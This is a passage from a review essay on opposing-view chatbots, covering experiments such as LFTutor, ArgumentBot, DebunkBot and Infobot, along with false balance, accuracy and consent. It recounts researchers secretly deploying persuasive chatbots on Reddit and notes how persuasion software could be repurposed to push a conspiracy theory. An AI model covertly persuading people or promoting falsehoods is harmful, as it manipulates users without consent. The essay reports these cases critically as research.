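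The last column does not show that self-persuasion fails, because the chatbot answered every objection people raised to their own view with a fluent defence of that view. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this discouraged people from reconsidering. The essay writers, who received no such replies, did report a better understanding of the other side. A fairer test would use a chatbot that helped people improve their opposing case instead of rebutting it.

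The results for style support the same conclusion. When people argued against their own view, the discussion chatbot narrowed the gap in ratings more than the debate chatbot did (d = 0.26), perhaps because it attacked their objections less. When they argued for their own view, the two styles did not differ significantly. Debating did not backfire in that case, though the researchers had expected it to by making people defensive, as debate between people can.

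The experiment also shows that opinion and warmth can change for different reasons. Arguing for one's own view with the chatbot improved both, but the researchers' mediation analysis attributed only 15% of its advantage in ratings of opponents to people changing their position. The rest must have come from something else, possibly the discovery that an opponent can be reasonable. However, participants who argued for their own view with the chatbot ended up with lower support for democratic norms than those who wrote an essay for it (d = 0.35). This may partly reflect the scale, because 44% of participants had given the highest possible score beforehand and could only stay there or fall.

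Two weeks later, 350 participants returned and did the same kind of task on a new issue, such as the war in Ukraine. Between the two sessions, those who had argued against their own view with the chatbot had become slightly more inclined in general to take other people's perspectives (d = 0.17), although their scores had not risen significantly during the first session. Among those who had argued for their own view, this tendency rose during the first session but not afterward.

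Zhu and colleagues compare the delayed increase to a *sleeper effect*, in which a message gains influence once people forget why they first discounted it. Here, people might forget the chatbot's defence of their view sooner than the objections they had worked out themselves. This explanation is appealing, but little evidence supports it so far. The analysis was exploratory, the comparison included only ten essay writers, and neither group's general tendency to take other perspectives rose significantly over the whole study. The measure also concerned this general habit, not the participant's opinion on postal voting.

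About 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own view did not do so, even though the researchers paid them well and asked them to treat the task as a role-playing game. Users who come to a chatbot for information would probably refuse more often.

### Questions instead of assertions

*Socratic questioning* is less demanding for users than a speech for the other side. The agent asks questions that lead users to examine their own evidence and assumptions, and they may reach the objection without the agent stating it. To choose a useful question, the agent has to find the weak point in what the user has said.

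Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built LFTutor, which does this using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model divides an argument into a *claim*, the *grounds* that support it and a *warrant*, the assumption that connects the two. In the paper's example, the claim is that a candidate is unsuitable, the grounds are that the candidate's friend was involved in scandals, and the warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. Someone can agree that the scandals happened and still question the warrant.

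On each turn, LFTutor checks whether the user has raised a new point of disagreement. It asks for something new if the user is only repeating an earlier example or assumption. Otherwise, it selects the first of four responses that applies:

1. If the user asks what is wrong with the argument, explain the flaw.
2. If the claim lacks evidence, ask for some.
3. If the connection between evidence and claim is unclear, question the assumption.
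4. If the argument is complete but clearly flawed, refute it.

A second language model then checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy. In the postal voting argument, the claim might be that postal voting gives more people a say, and the grounds might be that more people send in ballots. The Socratic question at the start of this section tests the warrant, which is that the ballots people send in count.

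Shi and colleagues first tested LFTutor on language models that played students and defended fallacious passages from US presidential debates, and had another language model judge the conversations. LFTutor asked for evidence adequately in 96% of them, compared with 11% for an ordinary GPT-4o tutor. A GPT-4o tutor whose prompt listed the common failings also reached 96%, so a model can be made to ask for evidence without the four-step system. But LFTutor held its position in 88% of conversations, compared with 48% for the tutor with the list and 9% for the ordinary one.

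The order of the strategies also mattered. When the researchers reversed it so that LFTutor tried refutation first, the share of conversations in which it guided the student well fell from 44% to 23%. A tutor that refutes first has to guess why the student holds the belief.

Twenty people then argued with both LFTutor and the ordinary tutor about passages they considered logically valid. They rated LFTutor more helpful (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and better at asking for evidence (4.20, compared with 2.65). Nine praised its guidance. The researchers did not test whether people became better at spotting fallacies in new passages, changed their opinions or felt differently about those who disagreed with them. Because LFTutor also explains and refutes, the comparison cannot show how much its questions contributed.

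A question that looks open can also be leading. Someone who asks what has to happen to a ballot after it is posted already has an answer in mind, and a user who notices this may feel steered. This matters less when the tutor has good reason to think the argument is faulty, as with the passages Shi and colleagues selected. Postal voting is different, because a supporter may know about rejected ballots and still reasonably conclude that the benefits are greater. LFTutor's designers count it as a failure if the tutor changes its position, whereas constructive controversy requires participants to change theirs when the other person's evidence is convincing. An agent that questions people about contested issues would also need to change its position in that case, or it could keep questioning a user who had already given a good answer.

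## Counter-arguments in group discussions

Suppose five residents use a group chat to discuss whether their town should close its high street to cars. Four are in favour and mention cleaner air, safer cycling and room for café tables. The fifth drives their disabled father to the pharmacy there every week but says nothing. Nobody mentions deliveries either, because none of the five runs a shop.

An agent that joins this chat has to look for arguments that nobody has made and for members who disagree but keep quiet. It cannot work like BEA, which compares the arguments a user has heard with that user's lean, because the group has five leans and their average is a poor guide to how well the group discusses the question. Two people with extreme and opposite views may cover a question well between them, while five open-minded people may cover it badly if each knows a different drawback and they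 talk only about the benefits they all know.

Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, cite an event in Colorado where, after discussing three political issues, liberals moved further left and conservatives moved further right.

### Detecting what is missing

An agent can compare a transcript with a list of known arguments, but a transcript contains nothing from people who stay silent. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of twelve political Reddit communities about topics that members considered acceptable to discuss there. People who thought most of the community disagreed with them withheld their opinion 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post it as people who thought they were in the majority. On one large forum, 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal,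 compared with 58.6% of active members. An agent that read only the posts would underestimate the size of the minority. Members would make the same mistake, which gives those who disagree another reason to stay silent.

Some people affected by a decision are missing from the discussion because nobody invited them. Fulay and Roy's tool transcribes a live discussion and has a language model invent three people whom the decision would affect, each with an occupation, income, political leaning and life story. In a discussion about the high street, for example, it might invent a shopkeeper. Participants pick one of the three, and the tool writes what that person would object to and what they would find missing from the discussion.

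Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 students at an assembly on making their campus more sustainable. Several of the invented people were small business owners worried about costs, and the students added questions about this to their list for a panel of experts. The students also reported more empathy for people with different views than before the assembly. However, they had taken part in other discussions that day, and the study had no control group.

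The tool might come up with the shopkeeper's objection, but it would come up with the objection from the resident with the disabled father only by a lucky guess. An agent would have to ask members privately to learn about that objection.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups have long asked one member to play *devil's advocate*, which means arguing against the favoured option whatever they really think. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and abolished the traditional position in 1983. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, whose research is the main reason to doubt the method, recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

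In Nemeth's first experiment on the subject, participants discussed compensation for an injury by computer with three others, whose messages the researchers had scripted. Two of the others always agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, and participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. The arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their own position.

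*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows that the advocate believes the position being argued, and found no difference. Participants proposed more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked the dissenter to dissent. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, because they cannot persuade that person to change position.

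Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They found that mixing people who favoured different options did more to prevent a one-sided search for information than appointing a devil's advocate. But a devil's advocate may help a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

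A language model instructed to disagree is in much the same position as a devil's advocate. But the dissenters in Nemeth's experiments were people, or appeared to be, so the experiments don't show how people treat dissent from a machine. They also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups decided correctly.

### How ArgumentBot works

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, avoided part of this problem by building a bot that takes no side. ArgumentBot joins ten-minute chats between four or five people about whether healthcare should use AI. To prepare it, the researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe, and two of them sorted the answers into a list of distinct arguments. The published list has 38 entries, of which 17 are benefits and 21 are drawbacks. The bot then follows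 these steps:

1. After two, five and eight minutes, send the chat log and the list to a language model.
2. Have the model identify which arguments participants have raised and which they have not.
3. Pick one of the unraised arguments at random.
4. Post it in the form "Have you considered...?" with a one-sentence explanation, without asking anyone to respond.

The bot chooses at random from the points not yet raised, which tends to favour the neglected side even though the bot does not estimate which way anyone leans. If a group has raised 12 benefits and 3 drawbacks, 5 benefits and 18 drawbacks remain, so the next post has a 78% chance of being a drawback. The bot can also give the majority view more support. In one chat, it mentioned that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms, and a participant who had just suggested a medical use for AI replied "exactly".

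Vuk and colleagues ran two experiments in the UK, with 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 in December. They randomly assigned whole groups to a chat with or without the bot and varied the name it posted under. Moderators' messages also had an orange highlight.

| Name of the bot | Distinct arguments per group, first experiment (mean) | Distinct arguments per group, second experiment (mean) |
|---|---|---|
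| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

These totals leave out the bot's own posts but include participants' replies to them. In the first experiment, a bot that posted three arguments raised the total by 1.5, so participants may have been repeating some of its arguments. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but also think the posts prompted new ideas. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the list, which has separate entries for the speed and the timeliness of diagnosis. Many people would consider these the same point.

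The moderator label mattered more than the AI label. Individual participants raised significantly more arguments with "Alex (Moderator)" in both experiments, by 0.33 and 0.23 standard deviations. With plain "Alex", the increase was 0.16 in the first experiment and absent in the second. The openly artificial moderator still raised the number by 0.15. The difference between the two moderators was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.04. For designers who have to disclose that an agent is a bot, disclosure may therefore have no effect or may remove most of the benefit.

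Participants noticed that they were seeing more new arguments, but they did not rate the range of viewpoints as wider. In the second experiment, people in chats with the bot rated members' opportunity to contribute and the representativeness of the discussion each about 0.15 standard deviations lower. The evidence for lower representativeness was weaker in the first experiment. However, members actually contributed as evenly with the bot as without it. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's posts, which often did not fit the conversation, felt intrusive in such a short chat.

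### Whether members become less one-sided

Vuk and colleagues asked participants for their stance before the discussion but do not report whether their opinions changed afterwards. The number of arguments does not measure this, because someone who favours AI in healthcare can name five benefits instead of four and be just as one-sided as before. A better test would ask each member to write, in private, the best case for the side they oppose, before and after the chat.

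Research on group decisions gives some reason to doubt that counter-arguments will reduce one-sided belief. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes a language model that drew out and summarised what group members knew. Groups using it shared more information without talking for longer, but the researchers conclude that the model did not change how people weighed that information. As with individual users, supplying a missing argument does not correct a bias in how people judge it.

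A more recent experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found better decisions. In it, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group shared and two that no one else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could reliably identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

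In two thirds of the groups, a language model read each new message and scored, from 0 to 100, how much the group would gain from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. It sent the highest-scoring option if the score was above 70. A devil's advocate message scored highly when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. The model did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not check whether a hasty agreement was wrong.

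All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) when the model wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote to each member privately. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) did so. Groups that received public messages also revealed more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

Because most groups received summaries as well as devil's advocate messages, the experiment cannot show how much the counter-arguments contributed. The measure also required a unanimous vote, and groups with the model were far more likely to be unanimous, so part of the improvement may come from persuading one last hesitant member. Unlike the high street question, the task had a correct answer that members could reach by adding up facts.

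### When one member has less power

Córdova and colleagues' participants were strangers of equal standing. At work, the person who disagrees may depend on the others for a promotion. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* recreated this situation with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. In each group, three people played seniors and one played a junior. Seniors read that they should protect the company's stability, and juniors read that they should prove themselves with bold choices. The groups then chose a team leader in one discussion and a contractor in another. Juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount.

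Each group had one discussion without an agent and one with an agent that posted after every eight messages. In half the groups, the agent wrote its own counter-arguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected this mediating agent to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could tell that a human member disagreed.

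| Junior's agreement, from 1 to 7 (mean) | No agent | Counter-arguing agent | Mediating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel comfortable expressing my opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| I felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| I influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| I am satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The mediating agent made juniors' experience significantly worse on all four measures. With the counter-arguing agent, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the outcome, but they did not feel significantly safer or more influential. Seniors' ratings barely changed with either agent. Only 12 juniors used each agent, and the researchers measured comfort and marginalisation with one question each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Juniors wrote longer messages with the mediating agent, which the researchers describe as increased participation,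 but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Across the whole study, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The researchers do not report this figure separately for each agent, so it is unknown whether either agent changed any decisions. If the counter-arguing agent did not, its benefit is uncomfortable, because juniors became happier with decisions that mostly still went against them.

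### Who pays when the group ignores the agent

Interviews help to explain why the mediating agent backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the agent's own counter-argument, and some were glad not to be the only one disagreeing. But when seniors ignored a junior's message that the agent had rephrased, the junior saw their own idea dismissed. Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent works when people believe the dissenter means it, and seniors reading a rephrased message had no sign that anyone did.

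The resident with the disabled father would face the same problem. Suppose the resident tells the agent about the weekly trip to the pharmacy, and the agent posts that some people may need to reach the high street by car. The other four agree it is a fair point and go back to discussing the café tables. The resident can now either let the matter drop or explain about their father, which they had hoped to avoid. If the resident had spoken first, the others might have found it harder to move on.

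The agent also made more work for juniors. They had to follow the discussion while writing to the agent, then wait up to eight messages for their point to appear, sometimes in words they would not have used. The researchers suggest letting the sender edit the text and choose when to post it. They also suggest having groups respond to each counter-argument before they vote, which would shift some of the work to the majority. Neither change has been tested yet.

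The harm to people who are not in the room is harder to see. One student at Fulay and Roy's assembly warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them. Language models predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately than those of others and sometimes caricature these groups, and people who are absent cannot correct how the tool represents them. The students could have used the tool's suggestions to decide whom to invite.

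## Accuracy, false balance and consent

The argument about closing the high street is partly about values. Residents may disagree about how much cleaner air and café tables should count against one man's weekly trip to the pharmacy, and no measurement could settle that. But the effect on air pollution is a matter of fact. If the town closed the street, someone could measure the change and see which residents had predicted it more accurately.

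On the question of values, residents can firmly favour or oppose closing the street without making an error. An agent can still help by making sure they have considered the reasons against their view. On a question of fact, a resident may already be right, and an opposing argument that then moves them towards the middle makes them less accurate, even if they seem open-minded.

Suppose closing the street would cut pollution there by 20%. Ines and Jonas both favour closing it, but Ines expects a cut of 40% and Jonas expects 20%. The agent tells both of them that drivers will use the neighbouring streets instead and that some of the fumes will drift back. Each of them lowers their estimate by 10 percentage points:

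| Resident | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Jonas | 20% | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |

The argument was true and relevant in both conversations, but Jonas had already allowed for the detours, so he counted them twice. Researchers who measured only how much people changed their minds would record both conversations as equally successful.

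An agent that challenges everyone could still improve accuracy on average if enough people were like Ines. For yes-or-no questions, the *Brier score* gives a way to check. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose many people are each 90% sure of something, and an opposing argument brings them all down to 75%:

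- For those who were right, the squared gap rises from 0.1² = 0.01 to 0.25² = 0.0625, a loss of 0.0525.
- For those who were wrong, it falls from 0.9² = 0.81 to 0.75² = 0.5625, a gain of 0.2475.

The gain for each wrong person is nearly five times the loss for each right one, but the group's score improves only if more than 17.5% of its members were wrong. If people are justifiably 90% sure, about 10% of them will be wrong, and the agent will make the group less accurate. An agent that always argues the other side therefore improves accuracy only among people who are sufficiently overconfident.

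### Experiments that scored accuracy

Most experiments on opposing chatbots used political or personal questions, whose answers the researchers could not mark right or wrong. The experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions with known answers. Some of its 192 participants read an argument for each of two answers before questioning a chatbot. Each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the language model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

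Before using the chatbot, participants got 55% of the questions right. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. Both groups would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time, which would have given them 75%.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model. They typically tripled the odds they gave to its answer, while the other group multiplied them by five. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate than the other group on questions where the model was wrong. But their Brier scores were about 14% worse overall, probably because caution also made them less sure of the model's many correct answers. As with Ines and Jonas, the two arguments helped people's judgement when the answer they were inclined to accept was wrong and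 harmed it when that answer was right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a longer exchange in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development, and a person then chose between the statements. In one debate, the true statement was that a US ban in the 1970s had held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that the US had only funded exploratory research and then given up. The researchers made sure that roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the wider topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

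Other participants questioned a single adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true.

| Outcome | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41% | 51% |
| Correct after | 58% | 49% |
| Began wrong and switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
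| Confidence before and after, from 0 to 100 | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The single adviser changed many minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it left people considerably more confident. An opposing chatbot is in a similar position, since it argues against the user's view whether or not the user is right. In the debates, the correct side had an advantage, as people who began with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as those who began with the right one.

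This is the best evidence here that hearing both sides can improve accuracy without much reducing the accuracy of people who are already right, but it is limited. A simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the difference between 58% and the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. When they asked people about a related statement instead of the one debated, 58% chose correctly, which was again not significantly better than chance. In other versions of the experiment, some participants discussed the debate with each other afterward, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

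Language models that judged the same debates responded less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs about the topics, reading debates lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Designers who test an agent on simulated users should therefore not assume that real people will react the same way.

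### Correcting a belief instead of balancing it

Some chatbots are *correcting* chatbots, which argue only for the answer their designers consider right. Such a chatbot would challenge Ines and leave Jonas alone. Its designers need to know the right answer, which is a reasonable requirement for a question such as whether the Moon landings happened but an impossible one for a question of values.

The best-known example is DebunkBot, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) described in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. At the time, researchers had little evidence that people could be talked out of conspiracy theories they already believed. DebunkBot held conversations with 2,190 believers. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

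DebunkBot gave a language model a single paragraph of instructions to persuade the user to abandon a particular theory. The software added the user's belief in the theory, rated from 0 to 100, and their explanation of why they believed it, so the model could answer their reasons. DebunkBot used neither an argument tree nor a model of how evenly the user had explored the question.

Later work suggests the result is fairly robust. *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations with GPT-4 in eight ways, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. A study published by the ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short dialogues also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* had a discouraging result, a median change in belief of zero, but only 15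 people in that study discussed election fraud, far too few to count for much against the larger experiments.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters that the speaker is an AI. They told some of their 955 participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the arguments in both cases, sometimes in a more human tone. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that belief fell by about 12 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 6 for other dubious claims. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference.

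The "expert" label misled many people. Asked later about the speaker, 45% of those who had seen the label described a human, and only 21% mentioned that the speaker might have been an AI. The title of a study of health beliefs, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, continues "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI", which suggests that knowing the speaker is an AI can make it slightly less persuasive. Either way, chatbots seem able to change beliefs without being mistaken for humans.

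The participants most invested in a theory often resisted DebunkBot, according to a reanalysis of its transcripts by Brown and colleagues that Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Some treated the chatbot as gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others became angry and wanted to stop.

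Wardle and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have left with stronger beliefs than before. The transcripts cannot establish this, because an angry reply does not measure belief, but it would be compatible with an average reduction of 20%. The reanalysis also found that the chatbot often asked open questions and reflected people's views back to them. These techniques come from a counselling method called motivational interviewing, which the chatbot's instructions did not mention. The researchers therefore knew what they had asked the model to do, but had less control over what it did in each conversation.

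### Infobot and false balance

A chatbot that corrects people may alienate those who already think that official sources are lying to them. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tried offering such people both sides instead. Their chatbot, Infobot, displayed eight headlines about climate change in random order and summarised any article the user picked. Four articles took the mainstream view. Of the four "alternative" articles, two alleged a secret plot and two argued against alarm about the climate.

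The first study analysed 177 US adults who scored either very high or very low on a scale of general conspiracy beliefs. The second analysed 58 people, chosen in the same way for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. Everyone read at least four summaries and then rated Infobot from 1 to 7. The researchers had at first expected conspiracy believers to trust it less, but they trusted it more:

| Rating of Infobot (mean) | Study 1: low belief | Study 1: high belief | Study 2: low belief | Study 2: high belief |
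|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.39 | 5.48 | 4.54 | 5.54 |
| General attitude | 4.55 | 5.98 | 5.19 | 6.25 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot | 4.05 | 5.86 | 4.91 | 6.09 |

One hopeful interpretation of these ratings is that people who distrust the mainstream media may ignore a climate scientist but still open a mainstream article if a chatbot they trust offers it. In the first study, mainstream articles made up 55% of the high-belief group's choices and 57% of the low-belief group's.

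People can choose an article without considering it, though. The high-belief group spent significantly less time than the low-belief group on three of the four mainstream articles whose reading times the researchers compared. They spent 13 seconds on one of them, while the low-belief group spent 30. They also read one of the alternative articles faster, so dislike of the content may not be the whole explanation. The groups in this study did not differ in how strongly they believed that humans had caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the high-belief group much. The second study fixed that problem, but a malfunction left the researchers without reading times for individual articles.

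We also can't tell from the ratings whether participants trusted Infobot because it was balanced. Dubey and colleagues didn't test a version with a different mix of articles, and the instructions told participants that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items". Participants may have been repeating that description, or they may have enjoyed a convenient way to read the news. The study also didn't measure whether participants changed their beliefs about the climate.

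The less hopeful reading is that conspiracy believers liked Infobot because it presented their theories as equal to climate science. This would be *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The researchers chose the four-to-four split, which does not reflect how scientists are divided, so a user who takes it as a guide to expert opinion will be misled.

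In an interview for Dolan (2026), *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dubey points out that scientists do not genuinely dispute climate change, and acknowledges that the feature that made Infobot appealing could legitimise misinformation.

Arguing the other side is riskiest for people who began with an accurate view. In the first study, 43% of the articles the low-belief group read were alternative ones, and some of these readers may have become less sure of something true. High trust in the agent would make this worse, because people are less likely to check a source they trust. The agent succeeds only if it makes people's beliefs more accurate, and researchers would have to measure that accuracy directly.

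A designer could keep both sets of articles and state how strongly the evidence supports each. It would be worth testing whether conspiracy believers still trusted a chatbot that did this. Dubey and colleagues instead suggest studying how much control users want over the mix of articles. Giving users that control may make the tool more popular, but they could also set it to show only what they already believe.

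### Consent and covert persuasion

BEA's designers wanted users to explore both sides, but a political campaign could use most of the same software. It would only have to make the rule that picks the next argument favour whatever moved people towards its position. A language model would take even less work to repurpose, since someone could rewrite DebunkBot's one paragraph of instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this worry, asking whether DebunkBot would be equally persuasive in the other direction.

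Users would struggle to notice the change, because they can't see how the agent responds to people with other views. An outside auditor could check for it by posing as users with different views and comparing the replies.

In one experiment, researchers covertly used chatbots to persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions. Wardle and colleagues recount that the researchers had no permission and broke the forum's terms of use, and that the ethics board at the University of Zurich responded quickly. The forum's members had agreed to hear opposing arguments, but not from a machine as part of an experiment.

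The studies of adaptive agents were much milder, since participants knew they were using a research system. But in their online test with 102 people, Aicher and colleagues did not tell participants that a model was scoring how evenly they explored the debate. Withholding this makes scientific sense, because people who know about such a score may try to raise it, but that reason does not apply to a product people use to make up their minds about marriage or voting.

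Users of such a product could reasonably expect it to tell them that it estimates which way they lean and chooses arguments for the other side. They could also expect it to say when it is switching sides, as BEA does, and to let them refuse. If the agent only explains each switch, users will know that it is offering the other side, but not that it is doing so because it has judged them to be one-sided.

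An estimate of how a user leans is sensitive information. Wardle and colleagues warn that transcripts of persuasive conversations contain political and health beliefs, and that details in them can identify people even after researchers remove the names. A stored record of how someone leans on many questions would be at least as revealing, so a designer should have a good reason for keeping it after the conversation ends.

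Consent at the start is also not enough if the agent leaves people misinformed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 18 people gave up a correct answer after talking to a single adviser. Researchers normally correct false information in a debriefing after the study, but Wardle and colleagues point out that this practice was developed for fixed material, such as a fabricated post. When a chatbot writes something different for each person, a standard debriefing may miss the claim that misled a particular participant.

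### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Designers may worry that an agent will stop working once people know what it is doing. The evidence on labels is fairly reassuring, although ArgumentBot's results do not rule out that an AI label removes most of the bot's benefit. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, telling people that the speaker was an AI rather than an expert made no measurable difference, but people might respect both. Boissin told Dolan that the researchers still planned to test an AI presented as adversarial or untrustworthy, which is closer to telling users that the agent will argue against them.

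Telling people about an agent's design is a stronger form of disclosure, and the evidence on it is mixed. Students who knew how Tanprasert and colleagues' debate partner was supposed to behave rated its abilities lower, but people who saw a browser widget's measurement of the bias in their news reading became willing to change their views slightly. Showing users their estimated lean might therefore be part of the remedy. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same opposing arguments and showing only half the participants their estimate.

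It would also be appropriate for an agent to lose some influence once users know that it selects evidence, since Batista and Griffiths' analysis implies that users should discount selected evidence. If the agent changes minds only while users are unaware of the selection, its influence depends on their misjudging the evidence, even though it is supposed to improve their judgement.

There is little evidence so far that concealment is justified even when a false belief is dangerous, for example when it leads a person to refuse medical treatment. DebunkBot's successors changed beliefs just as well when people knew they were talking to an AI. Concealment also does harm if users discover it. Some of DebunkBot's participants already argued that liberals program all AI chatbots, and Wardle and colleagues worry that a bad experience with one persuasive chatbot could affect how people treat other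 chatbots.

A more certain drawback of an override is that some users will use it to avoid the other side entirely. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, at most a quarter picked the challenging one. However, users in BEA's laboratory tests could return to the previous argument after a switch but seldom did, which suggests that many people will tolerate an occasional challenge if they can refuse it. An agent could let users skip one opposing argument without turning off later ones, and offer a separate setting that turns them all off.
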